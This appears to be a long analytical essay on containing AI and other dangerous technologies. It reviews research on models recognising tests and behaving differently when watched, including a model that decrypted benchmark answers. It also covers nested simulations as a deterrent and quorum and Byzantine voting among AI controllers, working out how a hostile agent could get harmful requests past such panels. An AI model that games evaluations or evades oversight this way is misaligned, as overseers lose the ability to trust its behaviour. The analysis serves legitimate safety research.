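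*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well current AI models recognize tests. It contains 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers showed the records to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation.

They scored the answers with a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The two studies' scores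 are not directly comparable because the researchers used different records and questions.

These studies may partly measure writing style. Li and colleagues found that all six models in one experiment rated records produced by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, as the most like real use. The model that produced a record accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which a hostile agent would not do.

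A model may be able to recognize a test when asked and still not think about it unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured both, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its results. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous remarks alone would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of tests.

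The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that a preview version of Opus 4.5 sometimes suspected that a scenario was a safety test but rarely expressed certainty. Anthropic reports that a later model, Sonnet 5, states such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models did. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

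Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. In each model, a simple classifier could use internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to a test of honesty contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The internal signal was also a poor predictor of which responses would mention a test.

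It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The model may also have inferred from the line what its users wanted, so a lower cheating rate does not necessarily mean that it was hiding anything.

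Anthropic's own audits also connect a model's awareness of being tested to its behaviour. A judge found that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

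Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of cause and effect. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. But Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers.

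Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour worse. Abdelnabi and Salem found in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) that some models comply more readily with harmful requests if they think nothing real is at stake. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which a model recognized a benchmark and decrypted its answers.

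None of these experiments caught a model behaving well to win its release, but they show that models increasingly have the ability such a plan would require. Testers have begun to treat this as a practical problem. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects evaluations for deception, so evaluators need to examine models' internal workings. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model talked about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

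### Simulations inside simulations

Saad suggests preventing an agent from knowing when the test has ended. The operators would put the agent in a simulation inside another simulation. If it escaped from the inner one, or if they appeared to release it, it would still be in the outer one, where they could watch it. They would also reward good behaviour or punish escape attempts after an unpredictable delay, so that the agent could not infer from going unpunished that it was free. Saad cites Jeremy Bentham, who in 1791 published a plan for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching.

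The aim is to influence agents that really are free. An agent that still suspects it is in a simulation has a reason to keep behaving well, even if it would otherwise attack the people who confined it.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that it is still in a simulation. It would gain *G* from an attack in the real world and lose *L* if the operators punished it in a simulation. An attack is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so the threat works as long as

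*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If an agent would gain as much from a real attack as it would lose by attacking in a simulation, it will be deterred only if it thinks it is more likely than not in a simulation. If the gain is 99 times the loss, it has to be more than 99 per cent sure. The method is therefore weakest when an attack would be most rewarding. It might not work at all on the apocalyptic residual, who are by definition willing to accept very large losses.

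Agents can also look for evidence of whether they are in a simulation. If the operators stage ten false releases for every real one, an agent that knows this should start out about 91 per cent sure that its release is false. If it then observes something 100 times more likely in the real world than in a simulation, its confidence should fall to about 9 per cent. The real world is full of detail that simulators would struggle to reproduce, and Chalmers expected a superintelligence to find clues that its creators had missed. The scores in *EvalDetectBench* suggest that today's models already find some clues.

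The outer simulation would have to stay convincing for as long as the operators wanted the agent to be uncertain. This might be affordable for an agent that controlled one robot in a warehouse. An agent that ran laboratories or talked to millions of people would expect a whole world to respond to it, and simulating that world might cost more than the agent was worth.

Doubt about whether the world is real could also have the wrong effect. Some of the models that Abdelnabi and Salem studied behaved worse when their actions seemed to have no consequences. A well-meaning agent that suspected everything was a test might not take a real emergency seriously. If the agents were conscious, punishing them would harm them, although the operators could use rewards instead.

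Nested simulations would probably be most useful for containing moderately capable agents that care about rewards and have little to gain from an attack. They might delay an attack by more capable agents, which would help if the operators used the time to find better safeguards.

### Approval by several controllers

If the operators cannot be sure which agents are hostile, they can still limit what any one agent can do. In *Why Civilization Goes Virtual*, Ivan Anokhin proposes doing this with logs, rate limits and group approval for physical actions, but he does not say how many controllers would have to agree.

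Suppose that 10 per cent of agents are hostile, and that three of five randomly chosen controllers must approve each request. Honest controllers always refuse harmful requests and hostile ones always approve them. The odds are the same as for five operators sharing a resource allocator. A harmful request passes only if at least three of the five controllers are hostile, which has a probability of

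10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

A single request from the agent has about a one in 117 chance of succeeding. If the agent can resubmit a refused request to a new panel each time, it has a 58 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 tries. Requiring all five controllers to agree reduces the chance for a single request to one in 100,000, but it also lets any hostile controller block a good request, and 41 per cent of panels contain at least one hostile controller.

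| Approvals needed | Harmful request passes | Passes within 100 tries | Hostile controllers can block a good request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 58% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 8 of 15 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 0.003% |

A larger panel mostly avoids this trade-off. With 15 controllers and a simple majority, hostile controllers can rarely force a harmful request through or block a good one. But 15 agents then have to examine every request, which is more acceptable for a few dangerous actions than for everything a robot does.

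These results depend heavily on the share of hostile agents. If 1 per cent of agents were hostile instead of 10, a harmful request would pass a three-of-five vote about once in 100,000 times. At 30 per cent, it would pass 16 per cent of the time. A hostile agent that could copy itself into the pool of controllers could therefore do more damage than one that kept submitting requests.

The operators could send a resubmitted request back to the same panel, so that further tries would gain nothing, but somebody would have to recognize a reworded request as the same one. They could instead suspend any agent after three refusals, which would limit its chance of success to about 2.5 per cent. That rule would have to count refusals across all of an agent's copies, because 34 copies with three tries each would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one success.

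Logs make such rules possible by showing who has asked for what. They do not stop an action by themselves, and an irreversible action may already have happened by the time anyone reads them. A waiting period between approval and execution gives people time to read the logs first. If independent inspectors used it to catch nine in ten of the harmful requests that panels approved, the chance of a harmful request succeeding within 100 tries would fall from 58 to 8 per cent. However, a compulsory wait could be disastrous in an emergency, such as a cooling failure in the data centre that runs the society.

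The calculation also assumes that honest controllers never make mistakes. If each of them wrongly approved 5 per cent of harmful requests, independently of the others, the chance of a harmful request passing a three-of-five vote would rise from 0.86 to 2.4 per cent. If they tended to make the same mistakes, the chance would rise further.

### Mistakes that AI models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42 and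 13 per cent.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing the best available models as controllers may therefore make a panel less diverse.

Later studies found the same problem in groups of models that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared the results with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. To estimate how many independent votes *k* judges are worth, Kohli used the formula

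*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. Five judges are worth about two votes, and no number of judges with this correlation would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as its best member.

Forecasts can be even more alike. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters.

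A majority vote can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5 per cent. But for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. This is encouraging for a panel that must approve requests unanimously, since one controller that recognizes the danger is enough to stop a harmful request.

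The share of problems that every model fails varies a great deal between tasks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that it was 5.2 per cent on a mathematics benchmark and zero on a set of 130 difficult science questions. The paper also points out that researchers have to measure this share directly, because they can't calculate it from the correlations between pairs of models.

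These figures are averages over questions that were not chosen to fool the whole group. An adversarial agent would look for requests that every controller would wrongly approve. If even 1 per cent of requests were like this, an agent that could find them would succeed far more than 1 per cent of the time.

Using models from different companies seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept the same one is

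*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one version of the experiment, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the mixed pairs still accepted the same false claim almost as often, 8.9 per cent of the time compared with 9.8 per cent. In another version, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

The formula helps to explain why. If two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims and have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept a given false claim 4.2 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 per cent, while halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 2 per cent. Making controllers more accurate may therefore help more than making them more varied, provided that their errors do not become much more alike.

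Hostility could also be correlated, for example if several controllers were copies of one agent or had learned from the same corrupted data. Nobody has measured this, but Kohli's correlation can illustrate the effect. Suppose that in 39.1 per cent of panels the controllers are either all hostile or all not, and that in the rest they are independent. A harmful request then passes a three-of-five vote 4.4 per cent of the time and a unanimous vote 3.9 per cent of the time, so requiring unanimity hardly helps. Most of the requests that pass do so because all the controllers are hostile together, much as shared causes dominate in the beta-factor model of failing backups. Without the correlation, only 0.001 per cent would pass a unanimous vote.

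The exact figure depends on the pattern of correlation as well as its strength. If the share of hostile controllers varied gradually from panel to panel (a beta-binomial distribution), panels with the same average correlation would let through 1.4 per cent of harmful requests instead of 3.9 per cent. Either rate is more than 1,000 times the rate for independent controllers.

A panel could include people as well as AI models, since people seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. People are slower, but Anokhin wants physical actions to be slow anyway. The panel could also include a simple program that refuses certain actions whatever the other controllers decide. The program would understand very little, but an agent could not persuade it to allow those actions.

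### The Byzantine generals

The voting schemes described so far rely on a trustworthy part of the host to count the votes. Several controllers sharing a robot body far from Earth might instead have to agree by exchanging messages, and hostile controllers could send different messages to different recipients. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease.

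"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to the others, but some generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal generals must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders a loyal general to attack, but a colleague reports an order to retreat. Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the colleague is lying, and the loyal general cannot tell which because the messages look the same in both cases. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that coping with *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals, which is four for one traitor, seven for two and 16 for five.

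A panel of five can therefore tolerate only one hostile controller. If 10 per cent of agents are hostile and the operators choose controllers at random, 8.1 per cent of such panels will have more than one. About 2.6 per cent of seven-member panels will have more than the two they can tolerate, and 0.3 per cent of 16-member panels will have more than the five they can tolerate.

The bound assumes that messages arrive unaltered and on time, that each recipient knows who sent them, and that nobody can prove to a third party what someone else said. Unforgeable digital signatures provide that proof. If every order is signed, a traitor cannot misreport it, and the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. This works only if messages arrive within a known time. If delays are unpredictable, the 3*f* + 1 requirement applies even with signatures. Signatures also fail if someone breaks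 the cryptography behind them.

Agreement among controllers does not guarantee a good decision. If the honest controllers all misjudge a request in the same way, even a perfect protocol will help them carry out a harmful action.

The guarantee also requires a limit on the number of traitors. This assumption is reasonable for a few computers that fail separately, but a flaw in software shared by all the controllers could turn them all into traitors at once. An agent that could copy itself into the pool of controllers could also exceed any limit the designers chose. The host would have to check that no two controllers were copies of the same agent before counting their votes separately.

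## Dangers and people that containment does not reach

Controllers can refuse only the requests they receive. Someone who builds a dangerous device in a garage does not ask a panel for approval, and neither does a government that stayed out of the scheme. Some dangers remain even for those who accept containment, because it does not change what people want from a technology.

### The four types of vulnerability

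Containment helps most with a Type-0 vulnerability, a hidden danger that well-meaning developers set off by accident. A sandbox can expose the danger if the environment reproduces it. Firing fast neutrons at real lithium-7, for example, would have revealed the reaction that the Castle Bravo designers left out of their calculations. But a laboratory could not contain a particle collision that began turning the Earth into strange matter, so the first such collision would cause the catastrophe.

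Even a clear warning protects people only if everyone with the technology acts on it. Bostrom thinks the pivotal developer could help with a Type-0 vulnerability by being cautious, unless "an onrush of incautious actors" then gets access to the technology.

With a Type-1 vulnerability, which puts mass destruction within reach of small groups, containment works only if nobody outside can build the same thing. It could not work if the ingredients were as common as glass, metal and a battery, but it may work for a few years while the technology still needs rare equipment and specialist skills. Bostrom points out that screening the staff of certain laboratories could reduce the risk during those years and let others prepare a defence. He also sees two gaps in the present controls on dangerous pathogens. Countries do not coordinate their rules, so an attacker can look for the country with the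 weakest ones, and the rules mostly restrict samples, although information is increasingly the greater worry.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have a reason to strike first. That reason would remain if they moved into virtual worlds on separate hosts, because an attack on a rival's data centres could destroy the rival's whole society. Hidden backups might deter such an attack, as missile submarines did in the Cold War, by letting the victim recover and retaliate. The rules of a single host could forbid attacks altogether, but the rivals would first have to agree to share it.

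A Type-2b vulnerability comes from many small harms. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt enough people. The host of a virtual world could remove the incentive by metering what inhabitants do and charging them more than the action saves. This works only for harm inside that world, just as testing a car engine in a sealed room does not reduce the exhaust from a billion cars on the road.

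### The developer who skips the sandbox

Bostrom describes a hypothetical case that combines accident and rivalry, in which the Manhattan Project's physicists calculate a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere and need ten more years to settle the question. They would want to wait, but fear of a German bomb might persuade them to go ahead. An account by Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, suggests that Hitler heard about a possible runaway reaction and that it may have further reduced his interest in the bomb, but physicists in America could hardly have counted on his reacting that way.

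A simple game shows the pressure they would have faced. Two developers, A and B, race for a prize worth 100. A developer who tests everything in a sandbox advances one step a month, and one who skips the tests advances 1.5 steps. If both finish together, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner skipped the tests, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that makes the prize worthless. The table gives A's average winnings.

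| | B uses the sandbox | B skips the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the sandbox | 50 | 0 |
| A skips the sandbox | 80 | 40 |

A and B each do better by skipping the sandbox, whatever the other does. So both skip it and average 40, though they would have averaged 50 with no risk of disaster if both had used it.

Now suppose that each developer also loses a further amount, *L*, in a disaster. If B uses the sandbox, A gains by skipping it only if *L* is below 150. If *L* is higher, they can both settle on using the sandbox. But if B skips the sandbox, A should skip it too, however large *L* is, because A faces the same 20 per cent risk either way and only skipping gives it a chance of winning. Fear of disaster can support an agreement between developers who trust each other, but it does not help if each expects the other to cheat.

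Sharing the prize has a similar effect. If the winner had to give the loser more than 37.5, neither would gain by skipping the sandbox first, even if *L* were zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) discusses a more general model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which any number of firms compete and each one that cuts safety encourages the others to do the same.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a longer race with the same two speeds. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Behaviour did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after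 their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. The setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster that ended civilization would hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that AI models playing the game followed more extreme policies than people did.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can race, pause or choose any speed in between, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. Racing forever is no longer stable when the risk is high, and the firms can keep to a strategy in which the leader waits for safety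 research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

A "low" risk in this model can still be alarming. Suppose that racing would increase both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, that keeping pace with safety would increase them by 10 per cent, and that the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the firms get. Together, the firms would earn more by racing unless the yearly rate of disaster exceeded 10 per cent, the difference between the two growth rates. At that rate, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 63 per cent. The firms accept this risk because the model counts only their own lost profits. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, firms that cared about everyone else's losses would slow down more readily.

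Sealed development can make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress stays hidden until release, and they assume it carries no risk before then, as if containment were perfect. Hidden progress still lets a firm that breaks an agreement build a lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating more attractive. Developers who want to restrain each other would therefore have to let outsiders inspect their sandboxes.

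In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. At the end of the month, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a racing model to the accord and attributes the difficulty of slowing down to impatience, the risk that each developer imposes on others, and the contest to be first. Internal audits might reduce that risk, but they don't change the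 contest.

### While most people still live outside

*Why Civilization Goes Virtual* does not describe how people would get from today's world to a mostly virtual one. During the transition, billions of people would still have direct access to the physical world, and the approvals, logs and quorums would not apply to them.

Suppose that each person outside the virtual society has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of triggering a disaster, and that eight billion people move in at a steady rate over 50 years. The chance of a disaster during those 50 years would be about 18 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if nobody moved. If each person's yearly chance were one in ten billion, a disaster would be practically certain whether or not people moved. At that higher rate, only about a million people could remain outside after the move if the risk were to be kept to 1 per cent a century.

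The people who stayed outside might also be more dangerous than average, since someone planning an attack would have a strong reason to refuse the controls. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization no matter what happened to them, might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, and the number needed to cause devastation could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Removing half of them would prevent devastation only if more than 5,000 were needed, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent. Removing 99 per cent would still leave an even chance of devastation.

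The virtual society could not ignore these people, because its machines would depend on the world they lived in. An engineered virus could kill the people who run its power stations and make its spare parts. A nuclear explosion would destroy a data centre whatever rules the virtual society followed. Robots could eventually take over the maintenance, and the society could spread its machines over many sites, but early on it would probably be more fragile than the civilization it was meant to replace.

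### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2025) that safety measures can do harm even if everybody adopts them. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall eventually. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall from a greater height.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

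- **Certain failure.** A safety failure will happen. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
- **Getting worse.** The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- **Comparison.** Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the time of its first failure.
- **Common decency.** People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

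Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion most readers will reject, that people should not make AI safer. They do not extend the argument to every safety measure. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for instance, does not help the instruments become more dangerous.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, that near-perfect safety requires fine control whereas causing damage does not, and that even if AI also helps with safety, its capacity for harm could temporarily get ahead.

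Supporters of mitigation argue that a more powerful system need not do more damage, since people can prepare to limit the harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation has the same weak points as prevention and that some damage, such as death, is irreversible.

The third group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, consider more than the first failure. A serious accident might teach people how to prevent others, or AI's benefits might outweigh the harm. Preventing a small disaster can be right even if the first disaster to happen is then a larger one. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved, people should save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but doubt that anyone can be so certain about future AI disasters. They add that if AI seems safe, it may attract more funding and become dangerous sooner.

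Whether the argument applies to a sandbox depends on how good the sandbox is. Suppose a failure would do 50 per cent more damage with each year of development, and somebody makes the system permanently safe after ten years. The table gives the average damage, counting the damage from a first-year failure as 1.

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of failure within ten years | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
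| 50% | 99.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 65% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 |

If development without a sandbox has a 50 per cent yearly chance of failure, a sandbox that reduces this to 10 per cent nearly triples the average damage, which is consistent with the argument. One that reduces it to 0.1 per cent prevents almost all of the damage. A mediocre sandbox can therefore be worse than none if developers use it to continue development. The benefit of a good one depends on the ten-year limit. If the system grew more powerful forever and nobody made it safe, even a very low failure rate would only postpone a larger disaster.

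The argument does not work for a technology that is already a black ball. Cappelen and colleagues note that if there is a maximum level of damage, their reasoning applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. The first failure of a black ball would end civilization, so delaying that failure could only help. The argument is stronger for systems that are not yet that dangerous, if containment gives developers the confidence to continue until they have built a black ball.

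A sandbox also differs from chalk because it allows harmless falls. If a program misbehaves inside and nothing gets out, its developers can learn from the failure and stop. Cappelen and colleagues accept that it could be a great idea to give the climber handles, which make the climb easier and also slow a fall. In the LessWrong discussion *ai safety a climb to armageddon*, one reader objects that the climbing example is a poor fit for a pause, the main safety measure people propose. Another admits that the criticism applies to their own proposals for making AI safe.

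### Whether safety makes people reckless

Developers might also respond to better containment by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. The expected harm from a research programme is roughly the number of experiments, times the chance that each one escapes, times the damage an escape would do. If better containment cuts the chance of escape to a tenth but developers run twice as many experiments, the expected harm still falls by 80 per cent. It rises only if the number of experiments times the damage per escape grows more than tenfold.

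Most of the evidence comes from road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for American cars had saved no lives overall, because drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. A later study of Munich taxis found that cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them. But a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers had become more careless. In a 2019 review of 23 bicycle helmet studies, 18 gave no support to the idea that helmets encourage risky riding, and only two clearly supported it.

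These studies suggest that compensation is usually too weak to cancel the benefit of a safety measure. Laboratories may be more prone to it than cyclists. A cyclist gains little by riding dangerously, whereas institutions often build high-containment laboratories specifically so that researchers can handle more dangerous pathogens. That choice may be worthwhile, but a fair assessment has to count the experiments that would not have happened without the containment.

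### Bostrom's remedies and a liberal reply

Bostrom's main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is preventive policing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. The system might have to be in place before a dangerous discovery, which could leave only hours or days to respond.

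Surveillance at home does not stop governments from attacking each other, so for Type-2a vulnerabilities Bostrom looks to global governance strong enough to restrain them. Together, surveillance and global governance would reach the garage builder and the rival state that containment misses. He acknowledges that they could also protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government controlled by the wrong people might never let anyone try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the surveillance system can operate, much like the quorum over a robot body.

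Bostrom also recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Containment suits this approach well, since researchers could keep risky work on pathogens sealed and slow while developing air filters and disease monitoring in the open. Containment would not be enough if defence remained much harder than attack.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. Its rulers would want to stay in power, so they would have reasons to crush dissent, block technologies that might strengthen their opponents and develop weapons for themselves. It also gives a reason to doubt that a world government would use its powers well, which is that existing states often subsidize things that harm their own citizens. Operators of a host that contained everyone would face similar temptations.

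The essay's alternative is faster and broader technological progress. If every black ball has an antidote, drawing many balls at once makes the two slightly more likely to arrive together. In an urn of 1,000 balls with one black ball and one antidote, drawing ten at a time reduces the chance that the black ball comes out first from 50 to 49.5 per cent. Doubling the pace of research would help more, since it could halve the time between a black ball and its antidote. But even discovering both on the same day would not make the world safe, because an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

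The essay's criticism of regulation is stronger. If governments banned a cheaper way to enrich uranium, companies that wanted it for power stations would probably obey, but states that wanted bombs might not. A rule requiring sandboxes could likewise slow careful developers and let less careful ones get ahead.

### Containment for everyone

Whether universal containment would need worldwide enforcement depends on what people need to build the technology. Some technologies depend on a few facilities that inspectors can monitor. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. Governments would have to find and control unauthorized machines, but they would not need to film people in their homes. AI development could be controlled in a similar way for as long as it requires enormous data centres.

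For something like "easy nukes", universal containment would need much the same policing as Bostrom's Panopticon. Someone would have to watch everyone who had glass, metal and a battery to make sure that nobody outside containment was assembling the device. Every country would also have to cooperate. If 195 countries each had an independent 99 per cent chance of enforcing the rules throughout a decade, there would be a 14 per cent chance that all of them did.

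Cooperation on that scale looks distant even for technologies whose sites are easy to monitor. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal in October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. A virtual society could try to police the outside world itself, using robots and human allies. To succeed, it would need power over every government, and people outside would live under the surveillance that its inhabitants had moved there to avoid.
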